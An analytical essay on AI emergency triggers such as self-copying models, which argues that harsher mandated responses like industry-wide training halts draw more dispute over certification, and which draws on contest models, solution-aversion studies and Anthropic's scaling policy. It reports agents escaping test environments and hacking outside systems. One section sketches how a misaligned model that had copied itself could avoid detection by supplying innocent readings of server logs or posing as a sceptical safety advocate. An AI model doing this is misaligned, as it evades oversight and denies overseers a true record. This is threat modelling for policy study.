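# How the Severity of a Mandated Response Raises Incentives to Dispute an AI Trigger

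## What an AI emergency trigger is and who can dispute it

An AI emergency trigger is an event or measurement that requires someone to act once an official body finds that it has occurred. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall far enough, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading crosses a limit. Since about 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have proposed similar rules for AI, aimed mostly at frontier developers, the few companies that train models among the most capable available.

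Suppose a rule stops all large training runs for 90 days if a government agency finds that a model has copied itself outside its developer's systems. (A training run is the long computation that produces a new model.) The self-copying is the trigger. The 90-day halt is the mandated response, the action the rule requires once the finding is official. The agency is the certifier, and its official finding is the certification. Severity is the total burden the response places on everyone it affects. A faction is any group, such as a company, state, party or agency, that gains or loses from certification and can act to influence it.

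No such rule is in force, but the event is plausible. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that several models, when instructed to, could break into a deliberately vulnerable test machine and leave a copy of a model running there.

### From the event to the end of the halt

Suppose an engineer at a hosting company finds a rented server running a model that nobody there installed. The process under the rule has five stages, and a faction can interfere at every one: the event, the gathering of evidence, the certification, the halt, and the lifting of the halt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a similar sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) starts from a failed safety test and ends with developers resuming work only after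 they reach certain safety thresholds.

The easiest way to interfere with a trigger is to not report the incident in the first place. Developers often learn of an incident before anybody else does. During security tests in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of two outside companies, and neither company noticed until Anthropic told it, according to the Beijing business daily 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Anthropic volunteered that information, but a developer that expected a 90-day halt to follow would have had a reason to keep quiet.

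Once the engineer reports the server, investigators need to show which model is on it and how it got there. Matching the files on the server to the developer's own model would identify it, but only the developer holds the original. Showing how the model got there is harder, because a thief or a careless employee could have put the same files in the same place. The certifier then has to decide whether the evidence meets its standard of proof, which is how probable the event must be before it will certify. At this stage, a faction can ask for a second review, go to court, or lobby the agency's political superiors. Even a failed challenge helps the faction, because training continues during the delay.

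After certification, the argument shifts to what the halt covers and when it ends. A developer could dispute what counts as a "large" run, split one run into several smaller ones, describe it as maintenance on an existing model, or move it abroad. The hypothetical rule has a fixed end date, which is simple but would let training resume even if the copy were still at large. If the halt instead ended when developers met a condition, somebody would have to judge whether they had met it. When OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September 2026, it kept that judgement for itself, stating that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, a credible pause has to specify what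 triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

The closest real draft to the hypothetical rule is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. Its triggers include loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The Department of Homeland Security would certify triggers, and a company that defied a shutdown order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would allow the department to order a shutdown, whereas the hypothetical rule would require one. A cybersecurity agency within the department would decide which companies, models and incidents count. Frazier (2026)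 objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals of this type leave it dangerously unclear who may order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. In late November, Lieu was still trying to get the bill passed before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Who pays and who gains

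The losses from a mandated response depend on what it stops. A training halt leaves existing models in service, while a compute shutdown also takes them offline because it switches off the machines that models train and run on.

| Who pays | 90-day training halt | Compute shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | A later next model; idle staff and machines | The same, plus revenue from models already on sale |
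| Investors | Slower growth in the companies they own | Lost current income as well as growth |
| Cloud providers and chip makers | Postponed orders | Idle data centres; claims from customers who had no part in the incident |
| Customers | Little at first; improvements arrive late | Immediate loss of service |
| Governments | Fear that a rival state will close the gap or pull ahead | The same fear, plus disruption in agencies that rely on the models |

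Two episodes from 2026 show the difference for customers. OpenAI's September pause left ChatGPT and its paid API running, 北京商报 noted. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, Roll Call reported.

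The severity of a halt also depends on its timing. Reuters (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially for a public share offering. A 90-day halt during a share sale would cost investors much more than one in a quiet year. For governments, the harm is strategic. According to Condon, President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

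Some groups gain when an emergency is certified. The public gains safety if the danger is real, but that benefit is spread thinly over people who mostly do not know that an agency is weighing a finding. Competitors can gain a great deal. Anthropic observes that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", which applies to any developer that is abroad, below the size limit or willing to cheat. If the rule halted only the company whose model had escaped, every rival would benefit from certification and might press for it on thin evidence. The agency that certifies emergencies also has a stake, since it acquires authority and budget by doing so. False alarms therefore have backers too. In the example, though, the halt would fall on the whole industry, and the best-funded groups would dispute the emergency.

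### Four ways to dispute a finding

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped test environments or exceeded their instructions. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No mandated response depended on any of these incidents, but the arguments about them include every kind of dispute that a trigger would attract.

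One way to dispute a trigger is to deny that the event happened. On 16 September the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang relayed an unnamed laboratory head's view that the agents in the July incident might have left self-copying instructions around the internet. 北京商报 reported that OpenAI did not confirm the claim, and Bolt (2026), in *Andrew Yang Says AI Has 'Polluted' the Internet With Self-Replicating Code*, rejected it two days after the broadcast. The claim was easy to deny because nobody had produced a copy of the instructions. But denial is also the easiest position to disprove, since finding them on a single server would be enough.

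A faction that contests the evidence accepts that something happened but questions what the traces prove. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm that detail, and the department found no evidence of any impact on its site or databases, according to Condon. The two findings are compatible, since a failed attempt may leave no impact. But if the trigger were worded as "attack" and the report as "no impact", the certifier would face a long argument over whether the trigger had been met.

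One way to dispute a trigger such as "copied itself" is to reinterpret its definition, which is less precise than it looks. Air and colleagues counted a copy as successful if it answered requests, and applied a separate, stricter test for whether it could make further copies. The commercial models in their study could not reach their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so they copied another model's. In a smaller fraction of runs, the agent downloaded publicly available weights instead of moving the ones on its own machine. It is debatable whether those models copied themselves. OpenAI has since described another borderline case, in simulation only, in which a malicious instruction makes an AI agent pass the same instruction to other agents, so the text spreads but no model moves.

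"Loss of control", the trigger in the House bill, is an even looser term. Gruetzemacher notes that it has no generally agreed definition and adopts a narrow one, in which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. A copy that engineers delete in an afternoon would not qualify. Yildirim (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*, reported another reading from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who called the break-in "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents". Bessent wanted to keep legal liability on the companies, but a faction could use the same words to class an escape as ordinary negligence and so keep it away from the trigger. Reinterpretation is probably the most durable of the four disputes, because no later discovery can refute it.

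One way to dispute a trigger is to attack whoever certifies it. In 2026 there was no certifier and the developers reported on themselves, so critics attacked the developers. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, called the doomsday scenarios "not grounded in science" and accused the laboratories of using them to escape existing law. Yildirim reported that Alex Karp of the software company Palantir made a similar charge about liability. When Anthropic called for the option of a pause days after filing for its share offering, Scientific American reported that some sceptics saw the call as business strategy. A government agency would face different charges, of incompetence or of capture by the industry or its critics. A faction can prepare these charges years before any event, without knowing any facts about it.

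All four are attempts to stop a finding. A faction can instead accept the finding and oppose the response. It might concede that the model copied itself but argue that a 90-day halt is still a mistake because foreign developers will not stop. Trump's remark about brakes was an argument of this kind, although he had also called the campaign for a slowdown a "hoax". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) makes a legal version of the argument, which does not depend on whether any particular model is dangerous. It argues that American antitrust law might condemn an agreement among competitors to stop development, even if they could verify it.

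Open opposition to a halt leaves the public record accurate and lets legislators weigh the cost publicly. It is much less useful under a mandatory rule. If certification automatically triggers the halt, a faction that objects to the halt has to stop the certification, so people whose real complaint is about cost dispute technical evidence such as server logs instead.

### Why anyone writes severe mandatory responses

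Speed is the usual reason for making a trigger automatic. In one test by Air and colleagues, a model passed through three machines in succession, the last on a different continent from the first, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help after the opening instruction. No committee would have met in that time. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends automatic circuit breakers, but only for accidental loss of control. The same framework calls for deliberate, authorised escalation with continued verification when a system is working to undermine its operators, which would include a model that copied itself to avoid shutdown. Stopping training runs also has no effect on a copy that has already escaped. The need for speed supports cutting off the affected machines at once much more strongly than it supports a 90-day halt across an industry.

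Deterrence is a better argument for the long halt. A developer that could lose three months of training will spend more on containment beforehand, and if the halt covers every developer, its competitors have reason to watch it. But the penalty also gives the developer a reason to hide containment failures, so its deterrent effect depends on how reliably those failures are detected.

The third reason is distrust of whoever would otherwise decide. Felstead recounts that a 2023 open letter asking all laboratories to pause training for six months drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused because each feared that the others would carry on. A rule fixed in advance takes the choice away from people who would face that fear during an emergency. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause training under set conditions was an early attempt at such a rule. States distrust one another even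 more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of training, and it makes verification central to the deal because the parties do not trust one another. In American law, a legal mandate also largely removes the antitrust problem Felstead describes, because companies that stop to comply with a statute are not conspiring.

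### The claim and what would count against it

The central claim is that the more severe a mandated response is, the harder the factions it would hurt will dispute that its trigger occurred.

The burden of a mandated response is clearly not the only reason people dispute an AI trigger. Within about a week of OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, Wilkins (2026) had collected reasons to doubt it in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*. One came from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who saw a habit of advertising danger to impress investors. Neither Wilkins nor Thickstun had a training run at stake, and no rule required anyone to stop one. People will doubt any alarming announcement from a company with something to sell, and the claim here concerns how much a severe mandated response adds to that doubt.

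The claim that more severe responses increase the incentive to dispute a trigger would be weakened if factions disputed findings with trivial consequences as fiercely as findings with ruinous ones, or if those facing a ruinous response routinely conceded the facts and openly opposed the response instead. It would also be weakened if a legislature softened a response without changing the definition or the certifier, and the finding was contested just as often. A rival explanation is that severe responses tend to go with rare and ambiguous events, which people would argue about anyway. The most informative cases are therefore those in which the severity of the response changed while the fact to be found stayed the same.

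## Why a costlier response draws more dispute

A trigger with a severe response pits people who want the certifier to find that the event occurred against people who would lose money or position from that finding. Economists describe such fights with contest models, in which rivals spend effort to win a prize and can't recover it. Effort here means anything a faction uses to sway the finding, such as lawyers, friendly experts, lobbyists, or the time its own engineers spend on a rebuttal.

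### A contest over certification

In the best-known contest model, the Tullock lottery, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) contrasts it with the all-pay auction, in which the side that makes the greatest effort always wins. The lottery fits certification better, because a faction can hire the best lawyers and still lose if one log file clearly contradicts its case.

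Suppose that supporters of certification spend s, that opponents spend o, and that the probability of certification is s/(s+o). If certification occurs, supporters gain B and opponents lose C, their share of the severity of the mandated response. Supporters choose s to maximize B·s/(s+o) − s, and opponents choose o to minimize C·s/(s+o) + o.

Each side keeps spending until one more unit of effort would bring exactly one unit of expected benefit. For supporters that point comes when B·o/(s+o)² = 1, and for opponents when C·s/(s+o)² = 1. Setting the two expressions equal gives B·o = C·s, so the two sides' efforts stand in the same ratio as their stakes. Putting s = oB/C back into the opponents' condition then gives:

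Opponents' effort = C²B/(B+C)²

Probability of certification = B/(B+C)

At these values, neither side could do better by changing only its own effort, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) applies the same idea to contests with many players, each with its own valuation of the prize and cost per unit of effort.

| Cost to opponents (C) | Gain to supporters (B) | Opponents' effort | Supporters' effort | Probability of certification |
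|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 4 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 100 | 64 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 400 | 16 | 64 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 64 | 256 | 0.8 |

In the top three rows, only the severity changes. When the response costs sixteen times as much, opponents spend sixteen times as much to stop the finding, and the chance of certification falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Supporters' spending rises until the two sides have equal stakes, then falls as opponents' stakes grow larger. Low spending by supporters is therefore weak evidence that the emergency was never real. Opponents' spending also levels off. With B at 100, it never passes 100, however severe the response, because opponents only need to far exceed what supporters are willing to spend.

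If supporters also gain more from a severe response, opponents' effort can rise without making certification less likely. In the first row and the last two, B is four times C, and opponents' effort rises from 4 to 16 to 64 while the probability of certification stays at 0.8. In both rows where C is 400, opponents' effort is 64, but the probability of certification is 0.2 when B is 100 and 0.8 when B is 1,600. An observer who saw only how hard the opponents fought could not tell these two cases apart. Evidence that severity increases dispute therefore does not establish that it reduces certifications, or vice versa.

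Whether B rises as much as C depends on why the response is expensive. A compute shutdown that covers every data centre holding a dangerous copy costs more than one that covers a single site, but it also protects people better. A 90-day training halt is expensive and protects people mainly through deterrence, so opponents' stakes are likely to exceed supporters'.

A more severe response may draw less dispute if its benefit grows much faster than its cost. Doubling the cost C from 25 to 50 while the benefit B rises from 100 to 1,000 cuts opponents' effort from 4 to about 2.3. This can happen only when the benefit grows faster than the square of the cost, which seems unusual, but it means that whether severity raises dispute depends on the stakes.

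The lottery also assumes a particular link between effort and outcome. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* studies a more general contest with an exponent, r, on each side's effort. An r below 1 represents a certifier who responds less to pressure. With r at 0.5 and B at 100, opponents' effort is about 3, 12.5 and 44 at the three levels of severity, and the probability of certification is 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33. Dispute still grows with severity, but under a severe response the finding is certified more often than in the lottery.

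A bigger simplification is that the model treats each side as a single spender. The few companies that would bear most of the cost of a training halt can easily coordinate, while the public's benefit is spread thinly. B should therefore include only the part of the benefit that organised groups will fight for. If that is a tenth of the 100, B falls to 10, and the probability of certification is just 0.29 even for the mild response costing 25.

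### When a stricter standard of proof is reasonable

A certifier without any stake in the outcome, and immune to lobbying, would still certify less readily when the response is severe. Suppose a false alarm costs K and a missed event costs L. If the probability that the event happened is p, certifying has an expected cost of (1−p)K and declining has an expected cost of pL. The certifier should act only when declining is the more expensive choice, which means when

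p > K/(K+L)

If missing an event does 90 units of harm and a false alarm under a mild response does 10, the certifier should certify when the probability of the event is above 10%. If a severe response raises the harm of a false alarm to 90, the threshold rises to 50%. Given evidence that puts the probability at 30%, the same honest official would certify under the mild response and decline under the severe one.

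The response has a cost even when the alarm is correct, so L should be the harm the response prevents minus that cost. Holding L at 90 as the cost rises therefore assumes that the costlier response prevents more harm, 180 instead of 100. If it prevented only the original 100, L would fall to 10 and the standard of proof would rise to 90%. Adding cost without adding protection thus makes certification much harder to justify, even for someone who takes the danger seriously.

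*Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) showed that when a court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, raising the penalty lowers the probability of conviction, so maximum fines for every offence may encourage crime. Earlier models of law enforcement had treated the size of a fine and the chance of imposing it as separate choices, which implied that a government might do best to check rarely and impose the maximum on everyone it caught. Andreoni concluded that fines should instead rise with the seriousness of the offence. An AI rule that ordered the same 90-day halt for a copy deleted within the hour and for one spreading across continents would conflict with that conclusion.

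The result is milder in the contest model, where the burden opponents should expect (severity times the probability of certification) is 20, 50 and 80 in the top three rows of the table. A sixteenfold increase in severity therefore raises the expected burden only fourfold. Deterrence improves, but much less than a legislator would expect from the statutory penalty alone.

The Big Questions' *How to Be Reasonable* (2016) offers an argument in the opposite direction. In its deliberately simple model of jury trials, a harsher sentence calls for a laxer standard of proof. A lower standard makes an average person more likely to be convicted by mistake but less likely to become a victim of crime, and in the model the protection outweighs the risk when sentences are long. Similarly, a severe halt might frighten every AI developer into better containment, which would add to L. If that effect were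 large enough, the certifier should require less proof as severity increased. The post describes the model as too simple to yield useful cutoffs, and the result depends on how well punishment deters, which nobody has measured for AI developers. There is better evidence for criminal courts, including trials at London's Old Bailey from the era of the death penalty.

A reasonable certifier and a captured one can both certify less often when the response is severe, so a low certification rate is weak evidence of lobbying. It would help if the certifier published its estimate of the probability that the trigger was met separately from its decision. A legitimate change in the standard of proof changes how high that probability must be to certify, but not the estimate. If the estimate drops when the response becomes more severe and the evidence hasn't changed, the response has influenced the finding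 of fact.

### Solution aversion

The argument so far applies to people who understand the evidence and act on their interests. Other opponents may sincerely doubt that an event happened because they dislike what would follow from it. The Bangor Daily News article *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) compares such people to a patient who questions a diagnosis that calls for a year of gruelling treatment but accepts one that a pill would cure.

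Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, named this tendency and tested it in four studies, some correlational and some experimental. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and a proposed policy. The policy emphasized a carbon tax or other regulation for some participants, and free-market measures such as green technology for the rest. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

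Liberals showed the same pattern on crime. Participants who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. This result counts against the simpler explanation that conservatives distrust science.

The gap between 22% and 55% is large, but the experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each. If participants were split evenly by party and policy, each percentage would come from 30 to 47 people. The design also varied the kind of policy people read about, not how much it would cost them. Kay told Duke University that the more threatening a solution is, the more likely a person is to deny the problem. That is close to the claim about severity, but testing it would take at least three levels of threat, and the climate experiment had two.

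*Not My Pandemic* (2021) repeated the design with COVID-19 in September 2020. Its 438 American participants watched one of two 60-second videos, which promoted either government regulation or market competition as the way out of the pandemic. Both videos ended with the same expert forecasts for deaths by the end of the year: 280,000 if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own estimates. The choice of video had no significant effect across the whole sample. Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video than after the regulation video, but only for the scenario in which people followed the guidelines. Strong supporters of free markets showed the effect only for the scenario in which people did not. The paper counts this as a successful replication, but the effect appeared in different scenarios depending on how ideology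 was measured, so the support is weaker than the original study's percentages suggest.

Other research on conservatives and climate change is divided. A study co-authored by Graham Dixon of Ohio State University, who discussed it in a Niskanen Center interview, found that highlighting free-market solutions made conservatives more accepting of climate change. Zhou (2016) gave Republicans paragraphs that tied climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters, and found that these messages hardened their opposition to government action. The two results may be compatible, because Zhou measured willingness to act and Dixon's team measured acceptance of the problem. A faction could become slightly more convinced that an emergency exists and still oppose the response just as strongly.

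Disliking the consequences of a response may not by itself distort belief. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) reports two experiments in which people reasoned the same way whether news was good or bad, and the null result was precise. If this holds more widely, an executive who would lose a fortune in a halt might still judge the server logs accurately in private. Solution aversion would then be strongest among people whose politics or identity the response offends, including many who would lose nothing from it.

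Some people also publicly profess disbelief that they don't hold. *Do you really believe that?* found that political differences over real-world data shrank when participants' payment depended on accuracy, although each side still expected its opponents to act on their public statements. A certifier could therefore learn more from what factions do, such as whether a developer quietly isolates its machines, than from their press releases.

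At the start of 2026, AI was a less partisan issue than climate change. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and described AI as not yet strongly polarised. That could change quickly once a rule links AI emergencies to a response that one party dislikes. In the four experiments in *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) paired issues that had not divided partisans with liberal or conservative solutions, and participants then split over how serious the issues were. Some exaggerated a problem because they liked the proposed solution, an effect the paper calls solution attraction. Two of its three authors also wrote the 2014 paper, so independent confirmation would be valuable. For AI, solution attraction would lead some people who like the mandated response to believe false alarms, in addition to the competitors and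 agencies that benefit from them.

### Why a mild first step can draw a severe fight

One remedy is to start with a milder response. An escalation ladder does this through a series of increasingly severe responses, or rungs, each with its own trigger. In the contest model, if the first rung imposes a loss of 25 on opponents, the chance of certification is 0.8 and there is very little dispute.

That works only if opponents believe the response will stop at the first rung. If they think there is a 50% chance that it leads to a rung costing 400, certification has an expected cost of 25 + 0.5 × 400, or 225. With B still at 100, opponents' effort rises from 4 to 48 and the probability of certification falls from 0.8 to 0.31. The mild response is then almost as hard to certify as a severe one, but it still provides only mild protection at the start.

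Supporters might also value the first rung more because it can lead to the second. If they value the second rung at 1,600, their expected gain becomes 900 and the chance of certification returns to 0.8. But opponents' effort would still be 36, nine times what it would be if there were no second rung.

The result is sensitive to even small chances of escalation. A 10% chance of reaching the second rung cuts the probability of certification to 0.61. To keep that probability at 0.75, the chance of escalation would have to be about 2%. The factions act on their own estimate of this chance, so a legislature that does not intend to escalate gains nothing unless developers believe that it won't.

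Opponents will be less alarmed if they expect a fresh hearing before the severe response. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) analyses two-stage contests with a decision about whether to continue. In a simple version, opponents in a separate contest over the 400 rung would expect to lose 80 from the response itself and spend 64 on the fight, for a total of 144. A 50% chance of facing that contest adds 72 to what they stand to lose from the first rung, bringing it to 97 instead of 225. After allowing for the small amount that supporters expect to win in the second contest, the first certification has a probability of 0.51. So a ladder in which every rung needs its own finding should produce a less intense first dispute than one that escalates automatically, though the first rung remains far more contentious than it would be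 alone.

### How a misaligned AI could use the dispute

The AI system itself may oppose certification. Suppose a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, has copied itself to an outside server and would lose that copy if anyone confirmed what had happened. It has about the same reason to prevent the finding whether the mandated response is disconnecting one server or shutting down the whole industry. But the more severe the response, the more people would also prefer that the finding not be made.

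Hardly anyone would object to disconnecting one server, but if the response stops training across the industry, developers, investors and chip makers will put money and lawyers into disputing the trigger even before the model tries to influence the outcome. The model would not have to recruit these people or reveal any aim of its own. It could offer an innocent explanation of the logs to an engineer who hopes there is one, or draft a persuasive case for a narrow definition of "copied itself". Many of these people would be asking an AI for that kind of help anyway.

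In the contest model, such help lowers the cost of each unit of opponents' effort. If it halves that cost, the probability of certification falls from 0.8 to 0.67 when the response costs 25. For a more severe response that costs 400, the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.11, a drop of almost half.

A recent experiment on political persuasion suggests that the most effective messenger would be one who takes a position people don't expect from someone on that side. Researchers had 1,983 American adults talk with an AI chatbot, and varied both the party it claimed to belong to and the position it took. Conversations reduced polarisation when a chatbot from the participant's own party disagreed with them or one from the other party agreed. The researchers wanted to bring partisans closer together, but a model trying to break up support for certification could use the same finding by posing as a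 safety advocate who had looked at the evidence and was unconvinced. A panel of technical experts reading server logs is a very different audience from political partisans, however, and the public and legislators who put pressure on the certifier would probably be easier targets.

*'Flooding' using disinformation* describes experiments on flooding an audience with conflicting claims about genetically modified food and sunscreen. It speculates that flooding works better on topics people already argue about, because making a real debate look worse takes less effort than inventing one. If this is right, a severe mandated response would also help a misaligned model by ensuring that a real debate was already under way.

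### Rival explanations and what they predict

People might dispute AI emergencies fiercely for reasons that have little to do with the severity of the response. The evidence may be ambiguous, the certifier may depend on one of the factions, or developers may fear falling behind competitors. These explanations often apply to the same case, so it is useful to compare cases that differ in only one factor.

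| What changes | If severity drives dispute | If ambiguous evidence does | If a dependent certifier does | If competitive pressure does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response becomes milder | Dispute falls | Little change | Little change | Falls only if developers lose less ground to rivals |
| Clearer evidence arrives | Dispute moves to definitions or to the certifier | Dispute fades | The finding still follows the certifier's patron | Little change |
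| An independent body takes over certification | Factions attack the new body | Little change | Findings change | Little change |
| The response covers rivals too | Dispute grows, because more factions pay | Little change | Little change | Dispute falls |

Ambiguity is the hardest factor to separate from severity because the two reinforce each other. If clear evidence makes each unit of supporters' effort e times as effective, opponents' effort becomes eBC²/(eB+C)². With B at 100 and e at 100, opponents' effort falls from 4 to about 0.06 against the mild response and from 64 to about 15 against the severe one, so severity still makes a large difference. Moderately good evidence can instead increase opponents' effort. If e is only 4, their effort against the severe response rises from 64 to 100, because they had been likely to win and the contest is now even.

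A dependent certifier may produce hardly any visible dispute. A company that certifies its own emergencies has no need to lobby anyone, because it can decline to make the finding. The choice of certifier has then already settled the outcome, so the lack of argument about the facts, despite a ruinous response, would only look like a counterexample to the severity claim. Counting public disputes would miss such cases. A better sign is whether findings change when the certifier changes but the evidence and response stay the same.

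Competitive pressure overlaps with severity, since falling behind a rival is part of what makes a halt severe, but it also depends on who else has to stop. A halt for the whole industry is more severe in total than a halt for one company, so if severity alone drove disputes, it would be disputed more. If developers mainly fear each other, they should object less when everyone stops. Competitive pressure also gives them a reason to refuse a pause without denying any facts, as the laboratories did after the open letter of 2023.

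Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, recounts a meeting of American cigarette executives in December 1953, after new scientific findings had raised the prospect of government curbs on smoking. The executives chose to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies, by contrast, flood the public with potential future risks. For most of the time they have done so, however, no binding response depended on what they said about danger. If harsher responses lead to more dispute, these companies should start asking for more evidence as a mandatory halt approaches. If they talk about danger mainly because it is good for business, they should carry on much as before, at least until the halt begins to cost them more than the publicity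 is worth.

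## Anthropic's rule to pause training, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed dangerous abilities that a future model might have and the precautions each would require. It implied that the company would pause training if a model reached one of those abilities before the precautions were ready. Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026. The employee who led the rewrite of the policy has described publicly how the prospect of a pause affected the company's judgement of its own models. His account is direct evidence on whether a severe mandated response creates pressure to deny that its trigger has been met, though it comes from someone who wanted the rule changed.

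### Thresholds and required safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to include the pause. It set four capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company had to strengthen its safeguards. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline for every model.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
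|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3: protection against misuse, and against theft of the model by non-state attackers |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4, which Anthropic had yet to specify |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
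| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security: protection against theft by states |

Anthropic ran a full assessment whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, meaning either a fourfold increase in effective compute (which combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Staff wrote up the results, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision. The standard of proof for certifying that a model had crossed a threshold was low, because the company would act as if it had unless they could show that it was unlikely to do so.

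If the safeguards were late, Anthropic could first use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security was in place. The policy described these steps only for ASL-3. For higher levels, the pause followed from a general promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

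The burden of a pause would have fallen on Anthropic, which also wrote the thresholds, ran the tests, made the finding and could amend the policy with its board's approval. It amended the policy in October 2024. Version 2.0 turned the threshold for autonomous replication, which is similar to the self-copying trigger in the hypothetical rule, into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that the abilities it originally had in mind did not need ASL-3 protection. That may be right, but a company that can rewrite its own trigger has less need to dispute whether a model has met it.

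### The exception for competitors

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version greatly widened this exception. Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would add little to a danger that already existed. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

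An exception like this should reduce the harm a company expects from certifying a threshold, and so reduce the pressure not to certify. It probably helped less than it should have, because using it would also have hurt Anthropic, which would have had to announce that its own products were part of a serious danger and then keep selling them. Williams and Freund point out that relying on the exception would also have given the company a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. The dispute would then have moved from the threshold to the exception.

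### What ASL-3 cost, and what came next

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite.

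The response took a lot of work. Anthropic expected the security standard to need roughly 5–10% of its employees. To block dangerous answers, it had to build classifiers that screen user requests and model replies, run them across its products and partners' platforms, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. But the company met these requirements, and Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, described the costs as reasonable. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without something very much like the policy.

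Anthropic therefore went ahead with a moderately burdensome response, even though the alarm may yet prove false. This fits the earlier formula for the standard of proof, under which a certifier needs little proof when a false alarm does little harm. Some of the pressure led Anthropic to weaken the response rather than dispute the threshold. In the same month, version 2.2 of the policy stopped requiring protection against theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that misuse by large numbers of users was more likely to lead to a weapon than theft by a few insiders. Karnofsky thinks that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. If Anthropic had to compromise somewhere, weakening the safeguard did less damage to the factual record than denying that the threshold had been reached would have.

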